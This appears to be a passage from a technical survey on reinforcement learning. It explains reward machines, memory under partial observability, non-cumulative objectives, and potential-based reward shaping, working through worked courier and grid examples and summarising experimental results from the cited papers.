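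A bolt also changes the objective, because the rewards it adds compete with the agent's own. To set them, the authority needs to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that the agent obeys the rules during or after training, and some rules may be impossible for a given agent to follow.

### Remembering enough for the reward and enough to act

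A machine can compute the reward correctly and still leave out information that the agent needs. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state $u_t$ and the current observation predict the next observation and reward as well as the complete history $h_t$ does:

$$\Pr(r_t,o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\Pr(r_t,o_{t+1}\mid u_t,o_t,a_t).$$

With a perfect machine, the observation and the machine state together form an MDP. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives an example of a machine that computes the reward exactly but is far from perfect. An agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which is visible, so a machine with a single state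 can compute it. The agent also has to remember where the path runs, and a single state can't store any of that information.

The common alternative to a hand-built machine is a neural network with its own memory, which learns during training what to keep. On the invisible path, five such networks succeeded in only 14% to 20% of episodes, compared with 6% for a network without memory. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, one network's success rate rose from 16% to 75% and another's from 14% to 31%. A memory is clearly not enough if the reward does little to train the network to store the right things, and the added reward helps some networks more than others.

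### Returns that are not sums

The same remedy works when the designer cares about something other than the sum of the rewards. A chemist who runs ten experiments may care only about the best result, and a network engineer about the slowest link on a route. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, convert such problems into ordinary MDPs. Let $f(r_0,\dots,r_t)$ be the quantity to maximise. They replace each reward by the change it causes in $f$, and add to the state a summary $h_t$ of the past rewards that is just large enough to compute this change:

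$$r'_t=f(r_0,\dots,r_t)-f(r_0,\dots,r_{t-1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=u(h_t,r_t).$$

The new rewards add up to $f$ of the whole episode, because the intermediate terms cancel. Bowling and colleagues used the same differences to turn a utility into rewards. Nägele and colleagues add a compact replacement for the complete record.

When the objective is the largest single reward in an episode, $h_t$ is the largest reward received before step $t$. The first reward stays the same, and each later reward becomes $\max(0,r_t-h_t)$. If the original rewards are 3, 5, 2 and 8, the new ones are 3, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to 8, the largest original reward.

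The policy also needs $h_t$ as an input. Suppose the aim is to maximise the smaller of two rewards, and the first is 1 or −1 with equal odds. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a first reward of 1, the gamble gives an expected minimum of 0.7, more than the 0 from the safe choice. After a first reward of −1, the gamble cannot raise the minimum, and it lowers the expected minimum from −1 to −1.1. An agent without a record of the first reward cannot choose correctly in both cases. Nägele and colleagues use a similar example to show that earlier methods, which left out the summary, fail.

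They also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low. Penalising the highest speed of the flight directly gave a better trade-off than the usual workaround, which penalises the squared speed at every step. The conversion also let them train agents on the exact Sharpe ratio, which investors often use to judge a strategy and which is the mean of its returns divided by their standard deviation. These agents reached a ratio of 13.3 on the years they had trained on, compared with 10.5 for agents trained on a standard approximation. But they overfitted to those years, and on later years the two groups were level, at 0.51 and 0.53.

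For the Sharpe ratio, the summary is the mean, the mean square and the number of steps. Some objectives have no short summary, and for these $h_t$ has to be the full list of rewards, which grows with the episode.

### Choosing what the agent should observe

A designer can sometimes avoid the need for memory by changing what the agent sees. Putting a "fragile" sticker on the side of the box that the robot sees at the door gains the same 3 points per parcel as letting the robot remember one bit. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, study the general problem of choosing what an agent observes. They ask whether the states of a given MDP can be assigned at most $B$ different sensor readings so that the agent can meet a target for the expected cost.

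In one example, an agent starts on a random square of a 3-by-3 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. If it sees exactly where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two identical sensors on the two squares above the goal are enough to match this: the agent goes down if it detects a sensor and right if it doesn't. With the sensors on the middle and right squares of the top row instead, the best average is 2.75.

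A sensor's usefulness depends on which states its readings separate. In another example, the goal lies in the middle of a row of five squares. A sensor that shows which side of the goal the agent is on lets it do as well as if it saw everything. A sensor that shows the distance to the goal also has two readings, but a memoryless agent has to guess the direction. If half of all moves fail, an agent that guesses by coin flip needs 10 steps on average. The ideal sensor for a memoryless agent indicates which action to take, so it needs no more readings than an optimal policy has different actions.

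How hard the general problem is depends on the policies the designer allows:

| Policies allowed | Difficulty of the sensor problem |
|---|---|
| Any, including those with unlimited memory | Undecidable: no algorithm answers every case correctly |
| Memoryless and randomised | Decidable with an amount of computer memory that grows polynomially (PSPACE) |
| Memoryless and deterministic | NP-complete: decidable, but with no known algorithm that is fast in every case |

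The undecidability comes from the policies. Even when the sensors are in place, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy with unlimited memory meets a given target over an unlimited number of steps. Konsta and colleagues show that an algorithm for the sensor problem would also solve this one.

### Learning the machine from experience

So far, a person has written the machine by hand, but several algorithms infer it from the rewards the agent receives. They first train a policy with the simplest machine, which has one state. When an episode produces a reward that the machine did not predict, they store the episode as a counterexample. A constraint solver then searches for a machine consistent with every counterexample, trying one state, then two, and so on. Training continues with the first machine it finds, which is the smallest that fits.

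For the courier, a one-state machine can assign only one reward to a fast handover. It can't fit both the first sturdy parcel, which gives a reward of +10, and the first broken one, which gives −10. A two-state machine that changes state when the "fragile" label appears can fit both.

If the parcels have no labels, the rewards still vary, but no event explains the variation. Corazza and colleagues observe that existing search methods then either find no consistent machine or build an ever larger one that fits the noise. Their stochastic reward machines give a random reward from a distribution that depends on the machine state and the events. They prove that two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy, so the algorithm only has to get the average rewards right. These averages are again the effective reward, with the machine state as the summary of the history.

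The algorithm needs a bound $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can stray from its average to separate noise from structure. It treats an episode as consistent with a machine if every reward lies within $\epsilon$ of the machine's prediction. The guarantee also requires that large noise not hide a smaller signal, because the algorithm may confuse two rewards with different averages if both fit in one interval of width $2\epsilon$. The unlabelled courier fails this condition. The reward for a fast handover can be anything from −10 to +10, so $\epsilon$ is 10, and the careful handover's reward of 4 falls inside the same interval. The method suits tasks like the paper's mining example, where market prices change the value of an ore by a modest amount.

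Most of these algorithms still need a labelling function that detects the events, and somebody has to program it for each environment. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines don't need one, because their transitions depend on conditions on the raw state, such as "$x$ is at least 5 and less than 6". The designer supplies only the general form of the condition, and the solver finds the numbers along with the rest of the machine. Krug and Neider prove that the method eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one if the agent sees every possible sequence of states infinitely often and the chosen form can express the true conditions.

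On the office grid, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one in every possible episode, and the policy was optimal. In the continuous office, one learned rectangle ran from about 4.99995 to 6.0005 instead of from 5 to 6, and the policy was good but not optimal. The policy also fell short of optimal when Krug and Neider supplied the true machine, so the neural network is at least partly responsible. The algorithm compares predicted and observed rewards exactly, so it cannot handle noisy rewards, as the method of Corazza and colleagues can.

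### When the event detector makes mistakes

Somebody or something has to detect the event. If nothing at pick-up distinguishes a fragile parcel, no machine can raise the courier's average above 4. A detector that is right most of the time can still give part of the benefit. Suppose the robot misreads a fraction $e$ of labels, equally often in each direction, and hands over fast whenever it reads "sturdy". It then averages $7-10e$. With 10% errors it earns 6, and with 30% errors it earns 4, the same as without the label.

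Above a 30% error rate, what the robot learns depends on whether the depot or the machine computes the reward. If the depot still bases the reward on the actual damage, the robot learns to ignore the label and handle every parcel carefully. If the machine bases the reward on the label it read, every fast handover of a supposedly sturdy parcel earns +10 in training, so the robot learns to trust the label. With 40% errors, its true average reward is then 3, which is less than it would earn with no label.

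Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *RM-VLM*, where the machine computes the training reward from images. A language model writes the machine from a description of the task, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, detects the events. Since the detector makes mistakes, the system keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it by Bayes' rule. The update uses the detector's error rates and what the designers know about the environment, for example that a drawer cannot open before somebody unlocks it. The method still needs a small number of manually labelled episodes to estimate the error rates.

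The results depend heavily on the detector. In a simple grid world where the agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colours, the policies succeeded in 98% of episodes. Methods that asked the same vision-language model to judge the whole task, without a machine, succeeded in about 0%. For a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and a window, keeping probabilities instead of trusting every detection raised success from 59% to 98%. When the arm had to close and lock both, it succeeded in only 53% of episodes, against 97% with correct event labels. The vision-language model was bad at telling when a drawer or window was closed.

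Parac and colleagues trained these policies with machines written by experts. They tested the language model separately, and it produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts.

### How large the machine has to be

Even with perfect detection, a machine can become too large to use. At the party, each guest may have had a drink, a snack, both or neither, so two guests need 16 machine states and ten need more than a million. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the automaton for a temporal-logic formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, so even a short formula may require an enormous machine. An algorithm that keeps separate estimates for each machine state then has too many to learn.

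A finite machine also cannot count without limit. Suppose a robot should earn a reward for returning exactly as many cups as it borrowed, and it can borrow any number. A machine with 100 states must end up in the same state for at least two of the first 101 possible numbers. It then rewards the same returns in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Setting a maximum number of cups solves the problem but requires more states. Storing the count as an ordinary number, as Nägele and colleagues do with their summaries, also works, but the machine is then no longer finite.

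Hidden facts can have the same effect. Malegaonkar and colleagues state that a POMDP with only three states can require an unlimited number of machine states to reproduce the expected return of every policy. In the tiger problem, for example, each further growl from one side brings the expected reward for opening the other door closer to 10, though it never reaches 10. A machine that gave exactly these rewards would need a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts of growls. But five machine states, for differences from −2 to 2, are enough to follow the best plan, which opens a door as soon as the difference reaches two.

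## Potential-based shaping and what it leaves unchanged

Even an agent with the right memory can learn slowly if rewards are rare. An extra reward for progress, known as reward shaping, can help, as it did on the invisible path. But the agent may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

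Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a simplified version. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for every step towards it. One step forward and one step back then earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so without discounting the agent can collect more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the agent also loses an extra 3 points for each step away from the goal, the same two steps lose 2 points, and going back and forth no longer raises its total.

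### The theorem and its proof

The paper that Klassen's slides explain, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), generalises this repair. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. The theorem states that the new task has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one, whatever the potential. The bonus is therefore optimality-preserving even if the designer's idea of which states are good is completely wrong.

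The proof only requires adding up the bonuses. Over three steps, with each bonus discounted like any other reward, the sum is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step takes the same amount away. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For an episode of $T$ steps,

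$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the environment picks the starting state before the agent acts. In a task that goes on forever, the other term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of $\Phi(s_0)$.

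This result is stronger than the theorem requires. Because all returns shift by the same amount, the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same. A policy that was 2 points worse than the best one is still 2 points worse. This is useful because training often stops before reaching the best policy.

The factor $\gamma$ in the bonus is essential. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and a designer uses the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ as the bonus. An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 gets +10. If it moves back one step later, it loses 10, which is discounted to 9, so it gains 1 on every round trip. With the correct formula, it gains 9 on the way out and loses 9, after discounting, on the way back.

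### What other bonuses can do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a bonus does not have the potential-based form, adding it makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment. The bonus may still be harmless in the environment the designer has in mind.

Suppose the depot adds 1 point to every careful handover. No potential produces this bonus, since it depends on the action and is never subtracted later. The courier's best policy still stays the same. Without a label, careful handovers now average 5 and fast ones 0. With a label, a fast handover of a sturdy parcel earns 10 and a careful one 5. But in a task where fast handovers averaged 4.5, the bonus would raise careful ones above them, from their true value of 4 to 5.

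*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains why a designer can safely use a potential-based bonus without knowing the transition probabilities. The total bonus a policy expects depends on how often it makes each transition. With a potential-based bonus, each arrival at a state adds that state's potential to the total, and each departure subtracts it. Apart from the start, these terms cancel whatever the policy does. With other bonuses, they cancel only for particular transition probabilities. A designer who knows those probabilities can sometimes find another safe bonus.

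The original converse assumes the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might follow any other. Designers usually know something, for example that a robot on a grid cannot jump across the room. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based bonuses remain the only additive ones with a general guarantee under a much weaker assumption. Whenever a state has two possible successors, the designer must be unable to rule out that one action leads to the first and a different action to the second. The designer may still know which transitions are impossible. The result covers discounted tasks that never end and bonuses computed from a single transition. Bonuses that depend on the agent's history need separate treatment.

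### A head start for the learner

If shaping leaves the ranking of policies alone, it can help only by changing how the agent learns. In 2003, Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed exactly what it changes for Q-learning with a table of estimates. One learner starts with estimates $Q$ and receives the shaping bonus. Another starts with $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and receives no bonus. If both go through the same experience, the first learner's error is

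$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

which rearranges to

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')-Q'(s,a).$$

This is the second learner's error, so both make the same update and their estimates always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. The usual ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for those actions, so the two learners also behave identically. A designer who stores the estimates in a table could therefore drop the bonus and add the potential to the initial estimates instead.

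A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the value of each state. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and its state recorded which flags it had. For this task, they based the potential on an estimate of the remaining time, given the number of flags left to collect. Shaping substantially shortened learning. The flag task combines two remedies, since the record of flags lets the policy act correctly and the potential speeds up training.

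Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's starting estimates are bad. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal value of each state as the potential on a 25 by 25 grid. With starting estimates of 0, the agent quickly found good routes. With starting estimates of −1 or +1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. By Wiewiora's result, these agents behaved like unshaped ones whose starting estimates were all 1 too low or 1 too high. An agent with low estimates tends to repeat the first mediocre action it tries, because that action soon looks better than the untried ones. An agent with high estimates has to try every action before it stops expecting something better. Wiewiora warns that low starting values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task,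 so shaping with a bad potential can be worse than not shaping at all.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for this equivalence as unrealistically strict. Setting the starting values of a neural network state by state is also much harder than filling in a table. A potential that changes during training cannot be replaced by a set of starting values, but it still preserves the ranking of policies if each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential throughout training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues use the agent's latest value estimates as the potential. The standard guarantee does not automatically cover their method, so they proved separately that it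 converges when the estimates fit in a table. They also report faster training on Atari games.

### Potentials the agent cannot compute

The equivalence has another limit, which matters more when outcomes are hidden. A memoryless courier has only one estimate per action at the door, so its starting values cannot differ between sturdy and fragile parcels. The depot can still give a bonus that depends on the parcel.

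This is safe because the telescoping sum holds for every trajectory, regardless of the policy or what the agent could observe. The original theorem concerns policies based on the state, but the argument also holds for policies based on partial observations, with or without memory. The agent doesn't need to be able to compute the potential. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this reasoning to extend the guarantee to agents with a limited view.

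A potential can also depend on what an agent believes. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) studies an agent that uses a belief state to find the source of a smell. A potential defined on belief states leaves the optimal policy unchanged for the same reason as one defined on states.

In the courier task without discounting, suppose the depot sets the potential to +5 at the door with a sturdy parcel, −5 at the door with a fragile one, and 0 everywhere else. The robot gets +5 or −5 when it arrives, and the handover takes the same amount away again. The rewards at the door become:

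| Handover | Sturdy parcel | Fragile parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, original | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fast, shaped | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Careful, original | +4 | +4 | 4 |
| Careful, shaped | −1 | +9 | 4 |

The averages are the same as before. The shaped rewards favour careful handovers more clearly for fragile parcels than for the average parcel, but the robot cannot act on this. Its best policy is still to always be careful, which earns 4. To earn 7, it needs the label when it acts, and the bonus does not provide it then.

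Shaping does make the comparison less noisy. Before shaping, the reward for the fast handover varies by 10 points around its average and the reward for the careful one does not vary. After shaping, both vary by 5. If the robot tries each handover equally often, the variance of the difference between its two averages falls by half, because $5^2+5^2=50$ while $10^2+0^2=100$. A robot that learns from the rewards at the door therefore needs about half as many deliveries for an equally reliable comparison, even though the depot uses what it knows about the parcel only to shape the reward and tells the robot nothing at the door.

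No potential of this kind can restore an outcome that the reward leaves out, because the depot's bonuses cancel by the end of the delivery, however much the depot knows about the parcels. Suppose customers never report damage, so every fast handover earns +10. The same potential changes this to 5 for sturdy parcels and 15 for fragile ones. The average is still 10, so the robot learns to break fragile parcels.

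The guarantee concerns the returns of policies, so a learning algorithm may still end up at a different policy with shaping than without it. Under aliasing, one-step Q-learning can misjudge which policy is best, and a potential that depends on hidden facts can change that error.

When the courier could decline parcels at pick-up, Q-learning without shaping learned to accept every parcel and hand it over carefully, earning 4 points per parcel offered. With the potential added, if the courier at first accepts both kinds equally often, its best estimate at the door is still 4. But accepting a fragile parcel now also brings −5 on arrival, so the estimated value of accepting one is −5 + 4 = −1. Declining is worth 0, so the courier learns to decline fragile parcels. Nearly every parcel at the door is then sturdy, which makes the fast handover the better choice, and the courier ends up earning 5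 points per parcel offered, apart from occasional exploration.

If the signs of the potential are reversed, the courier instead learns to decline sturdy parcels and deliver fragile ones carefully, earning 2 points per parcel offered. Neither potential changes the return of any policy, yet one leads Q-learning to a better policy and the other to a worse one. An algorithm that averages the returns of complete episodes would value each choice at pick-up as before, because the +5 or −5 on arrival cancels at the handover.

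### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Shaping adds the potential of each state the agent enters and subtracts it at the next step. The final state has no next step, so the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return. This term depends on where the agent finishes, and therefore on what it did.

Suppose the depot sets a potential of +5 for a delivery that ends early, as every fast handover does. For a courier without labels, the average for a fast handover rises from 0 to 5 while the average for a careful one stays at 4, so fast handovers become the best choice. Under the original scoring, this new policy averages 0, compared with 4 for the old one. A courier that remembers the label would still handle fragile parcels carefully, since −10 + 5 is less than 4, but with a potential of +15 it would choose fast handovers for those too.

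Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent one step away from both compares $1000\gamma$ with $100+10\gamma$, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last step, does not work because the potential of the second-last state remains in the sum of shaping rewards. The shaping reward on the last step has to be $-\Phi(s_{T-1})$, which is what the formula gives if the final state has a potential of zero.

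If every episode ends in a goal and there is no discounting, giving all final states the same potential also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it adds the same constant to every return. With discounting, the constant is reduced less in shorter episodes, so it can change how quickly the optimal policy finishes.

Grześ sets the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, including at a time limit, even if the same state would have its usual potential in a longer episode. This is right if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit only interrupts training on a task that would otherwise continue, the learning algorithm can estimate the rest of the return and use the usual potential in that estimate.

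Short-sighted planning is an exception to the rule. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues add a score for the quality of the agent's beliefs to help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. The last potential has to stay in the sum here because it represents everything beyond the planner's horizon. It can change the plan, as intended, and Grześ notes that the guarantee then holds only as the horizon approaches infinity.

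A designer could also use a final potential to penalise broken parcels when the original reward omits them. This might well be an improvement, but it changes the objective, so the theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

### What happened to agents with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the theory with 160 training runs, reported in a preprint. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of either wall or lava with a single opening blocked the way, and the map changed every episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode. The agent earned between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on its speed, and nothing otherwise. It had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of squares.

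They trained it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and changed only the reward between conditions. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal. Another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled both so that the potential was −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and computed them from the full map, which the agent never saw. Each combination of reward, task and view had ten runs with different random seeds. The table gives the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so faster learning gives a higher score:

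| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava maps, the unshaped agent mostly failed because it could not find the opening. With the larger view, in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time, it had not crossed the line of lava. The shortest-path potential rewarded each step towards the opening, which helped with both views. The straight-line potential often directed the agent straight at the lava and brought no clear benefit. On the wall maps, the unshaped agent already did well, so shaping could improve little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning on these maps.

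The agent also died more often early in training with shaping. During the first 500,000 of 3 million steps with the larger view, lava ended 23% of episodes without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%. This can happen because lava is a final state, so the rule about final states sets its potential to 0, which is higher than the negative potential of any square beside it. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

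Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 whether the agent burns or reaches the goal, so dying never becomes the best policy. But the agent has to learn this while receiving a large reward for a fatal step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava, which did not speed up learning and made the bonus for the fatal step even larger.

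For comparison, they rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance without penalising moves away. All 20 runs with this bonus failed, and the agents moved in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. Repeated forever, this has a discounted value of about 2, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. This is the same problem as in the bicycle example, and it did not occur when the same distance information was used as a potential.

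Some agents with a proper potential also got stuck. On the wall maps with the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned to reach the goal, possibly because a negative potential rewards an agent for standing still. If $s'=s$, the bonus is $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s)$, which is 0.01 per step at the starting distance with $\gamma = 0.99$. Over the full 324 steps, this adds up to 3.24 without discounting and about 0.96 with it. The discounted total is close to the 1 that every finished episode receives, so the theorem still holds. But PPO estimates an action's value partly from short stretches of reward, and the training software rescales the rewards.

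To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in final states. The agent then received a small penalty for standing still instead of a bonus. Two of the ten new runs still failed, so the bonus for standing still cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest two other causes, which they did not test. The rescaling may distort the bonuses, or the critic, which estimates expected return during training, may be unable to predict a bonus that depends on a map it is not given as input.

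Ten seeds per condition are enough to detect large effects. The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 and 0.34 on the lava maps, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.010 after correction for multiple comparisons. Its advantage over no shaping was less certain with the larger view (p = 0.0499) than with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered these comparisons in advance. They treat the death rates as exploratory, though the increase under the straight-line potential is large with both views.

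The stuck runs are much weaker evidence. Three of the ten shaped runs failed, while none of the ten unshaped runs failed on the same maps. But if shaping made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the same group about 21% of the time. The true failure rate with shaping could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The experiment also found no clear sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule this out.

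All the runs used small grids and one set of PPO settings. The shortest-path potential both rewarded progress and brought information from the full map into training. No run gave that information to the critic without the bonus, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

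## Making history-dependent bonuses safe to add

The potentials in the original theorem give each state a fixed score, so a given step earns the same bonus whenever the agent takes it. Many useful bonuses depend instead on the history of the episode, or of the whole training run, so no fixed potential on states can produce them. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching places it has rarely visited, so it shrinks with each visit. A curiosity bonus rewards observations that a second neural network fails to predict, so it shrinks as that network learns. Researchers call such bonuses intrinsic motivation and use them mostly where the true reward is rare.

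These bonuses can also change the best policy. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, recall an agent that earned a bonus when its predictions were poor and became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. No network can learn to predict random images, so the bonus never runs out.

A bonus that runs out can still cause delay. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) used a small grid world called DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. Their novelty bonus was $\alpha/n$ for the $n$-th visit to a square in an episode. Suppose the agent could collect the reward now but instead waits one step on a square it has already visited $n$ times. It loses $1-\gamma$ through discounting and gains a bonus of $\alpha/(n+1)$. With $\gamma=0.995$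 and $\alpha=0.02$, it loses 0.005 and gains 0.01 after one visit or 0.0067 after two, so the best policy is to wait. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.005$, it loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025.

### A conversion that failed

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to make any advice safe, called dynamic potential-based advice. An adviser assigns a bonus $R^{\text{expert}}(s,a)$ to each action. While the agent trains, the algorithm learns a potential $\Phi(s,a)$, which is the value function for the advice with its sign reversed, and pays the agent

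$$F=\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s',a')-\Phi_t(s,a).$$

They claimed that if the potential starts at zero everywhere, an agent that acts on its learned values as usual will still find the original best policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the claim is false. At step $t$, the sum of the bonuses telescopes to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the current potential of the action the agent is about to take. The 2015 proof used the initial potential $\Phi_0$ instead, which is correct only for the first step. Because $\Phi_t$ differs between actions, it can change which action looks best. Once the potential has converged, the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$ averages exactly $R^{\text{expert}}(s,a)$, so the agent receives the plain advice as a bonus and nothing prevents it from changing the optimal policy.

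Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid with $\gamma=0.3$, a reward of 1 at the goal, and an adviser that gives a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal gets 1 by finishing. If it keeps stepping away and coming back forever, the discounted bonuses add up to $1+0.3^2+0.3^4+\dots\approx1.10$. The agent did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration.

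To correct this, the agent adds the current potential back and chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\Phi_t(s,a)$. The corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Because of the reversed sign, good advice keeps lowering the potential. The agent therefore adds back a lower potential than the ones that shaped its earlier rewards, which biases it against the actions the adviser recommends.

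Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns $Q$ from the true reward and $\Phi$ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)-\xi\,\Phi(s,a)$. The weight $\xi$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, after which the advice has no influence. PIES recovered from bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned how quickly $\xi$ fell to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, it reached 0 over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, a choice a designer cannot make without knowing how good the advice is.

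### Paying the bonus and taking it back

The method of Forbes and colleagues, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), keeps the bonus at full strength but takes it all back on the last step of each episode. Let $U_t$ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step $t$ to the end. Then each bonus is

$$F_t=U_t-\gamma U_{t+1},$$

which is already a potential-based bonus with $\Phi_t=-U_t$. Nobody has to know $U_t$ in advance, since the agent only ever receives the difference. Any trouble comes from the end of the episode.

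In an episode of $N$ steps, the shaping still to come at step $t$ adds up to $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N-\Phi_t$. Forbes and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if the expected value of this expression does not depend on the action at step $t$. The earlier rule, a potential of zero at the end, meets this boundary condition when $\Phi_t$ is fixed before the agent acts. Here it would leave $U_t$, which depends on what the agent does next. PBIM therefore sets the final potential to $-U_0/\gamma^N$, so that the parts that depend on the action cancel. The agent receives

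$$F'_t=\begin{cases}F_t & \text{for } t<N-1,\\[2pt] -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n & \text{for } t=N-1.\end{cases}$$

For example, take an episode of three steps with $\gamma=0.5$ and a bonus of 1 for entering a new square. The first step leads to a new square. On the second, the agent can enter another new square or return to an old one, and the third step ends the episode.

| Second step | Original bonuses | Discounted total | PBIM bonuses | Discounted total | Still to come at the second step |
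|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New square | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1, 1, −6 | 0 | −2 |
| Old square | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, −4 | 0 | −2 |

To undo the discounting, PBIM subtracts 4 points for the first step's bonus and 2 for the second's. When the agent chooses its second step, the discounted sum of the bonuses and deductions still to come is −2 whether or not it moves to the new square, so the bonus no longer gives it a reason to prefer that square.

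The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. Novelty and curiosity bonuses satisfy this assumption, but empowerment bonuses do not, because they reward states according to how much the agent's future actions can influence.

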